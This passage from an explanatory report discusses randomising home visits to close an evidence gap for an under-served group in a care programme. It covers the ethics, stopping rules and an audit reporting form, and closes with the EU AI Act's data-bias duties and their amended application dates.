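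The plan should record the probability of choosing each action, so that the analyst doesn't have to estimate it. Choosing actions by a known rule also removes unrecorded confounders. As Wang and colleagues point out, the PowerED data automatically meet the assumption of no unrecorded confounders, because a program chose each call from recorded information alone.

#### Is it ethical?

Randomising is easiest to justify when informed people can't tell which option is better and nobody loses a service they would otherwise have had. Both conditions could hold in group B. The results of the ten visits are consistent with visits being either better or worse than calls, and members who aren't drawn would get the same care as before.

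One objection is that visits probably help, so group B should get them. This is a strong argument if the plan has enough staff to visit everyone. It could then visit all 500 members in random order and compare those visited early with those still waiting. If there aren't enough visits for everyone, a lottery is fairer than the habits that produced ten visits among 500 members.

Another objection is that the people who were treated worst would now also carry the burden of an experiment. The plan can reduce this burden but not remove it. Members should be able to refuse a visit without losing anything else. People from group B should help plan the study, and someone outside the programme should review it.

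The case for randomising is weaker where a wrong action can kill or where the options clearly aren't equal. In intensive care, a hospital should randomise only between treatments that informed clinicians would both consider reasonable for that patient, and only with ethical review. When the lender Monedo approved loans at random, two-thirds of the borrowers fell at least three months behind, which cost Monedo money and may have harmed the borrowers.

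#### A safe start

The plan could begin with 20 visits and pause if eight or fewer succeed. If visits succeed 60% of the time, as calls do, the chance of pausing by mistake is about 6%. If visits succeed only 40% of the time, the chance of pausing is about 60%. A single early check can miss serious harm, so the plan should include repeated checks as results come in.

Care workers should be able to override the lottery when a member clearly needs a visit or when a visit would be unsafe, and they should write down why. The analyst should then compare members by what the lottery assigned, because comparing them by what they actually got would let the care workers' judgement influence the results again.

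Randomising doesn't correct the outcome records, so the plan also has to find study members' missing hospital admissions, either from a regional database or by contacting each member.

### A reporting form

The one-page form below gives the audit results for the policy of visiting everyone. It assumes that group B's missing admissions have been discovered but the log has not yet been corrected.

| | Group A | Group B, in town | Group B, rural |
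|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2,000 | 380 | 120 |
| Matching cases (visits) | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Effective sample size, before any capping | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Largest weight | 2 | 38 | Undefined |
| Recorded success under past practice | 75% | 60.3% | 60% |
| Estimated success with visits (95% interval) | 80% (77% to 82%) | 70% (40% to 89%) | Unknown (0% to 100%) |
| Rule for excluding the region | Not excluded | Effective sample size below 81 | No visits to rural members of group B |
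| Break-even Λ | 1.5 | 1.33 | None, because there were no visits |
| Break-even Λ, allowing for chance | 1.33 | Below 1, so chance alone could explain the advantage | None |
| Outcome check | No missing admissions found | A quarter of admissions missing | A quarter of admissions missing |
| Action taken | Extend visits in random order | Lottery for 81 visits, care workers decide the rest | Lottery for 81 visits, care workers decide the rest |
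| Next review | After six months | After 20 visits | After 20 visits |

An auditor should attach the dated list of groups and cut-offs, the version of the policy, and the name of whoever approved the action.

The bottom rows involve a choice that can't be made from the numbers alone. Visiting the 1,000 members of group A who got only a call could prevent about 100 admissions a year, but it would widen the gap between the groups while group B waits for results. Holding back all those visits would keep the gap smaller without helping anyone in group B. A compromise is to use the first 162 new visits for the lottery. If that delays visits to 162 members of group A for a year, that group could have about 16 more admissions. The lottery visits could prevent about as many in group B if they work equally well there.

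### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will legally require providers of high-risk systems to do some of this work. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include credit scoring, recruitment tools, and safety components in products such as surgical robots.

Article 10 of the Act covers the data used to train and test such systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take particular care when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens in the policing and lending feedback loops. They must take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. They must also identify any data gaps that prevent compliance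 and work out how to address those gaps.

The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the provider intends the system to be used on, and must account for the setting. The article doesn't cover propensities or how often each group got each action. Group B makes up 20% of both the plan's members and its log, so the log could seem representative despite containing only ten visits to the group. The duty to identify data gaps fits this problem better, and a form like the one above would be a reasonable way to document it.

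These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same dates. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the rules for Annex III uses were originally due on 2 August 2026.

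Systems already in use before these dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The official technical standards that help providers show compliance are also late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, and it covers quality management.

An audit by ethnicity or health needs sensitive data, which European law normally restricts. *Article 4a*, a new provision reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do. They must limit access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Organisations that only use a high-risk system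 may process sensitive data under the same conditions, but this provision doesn't oblige them to look for bias.
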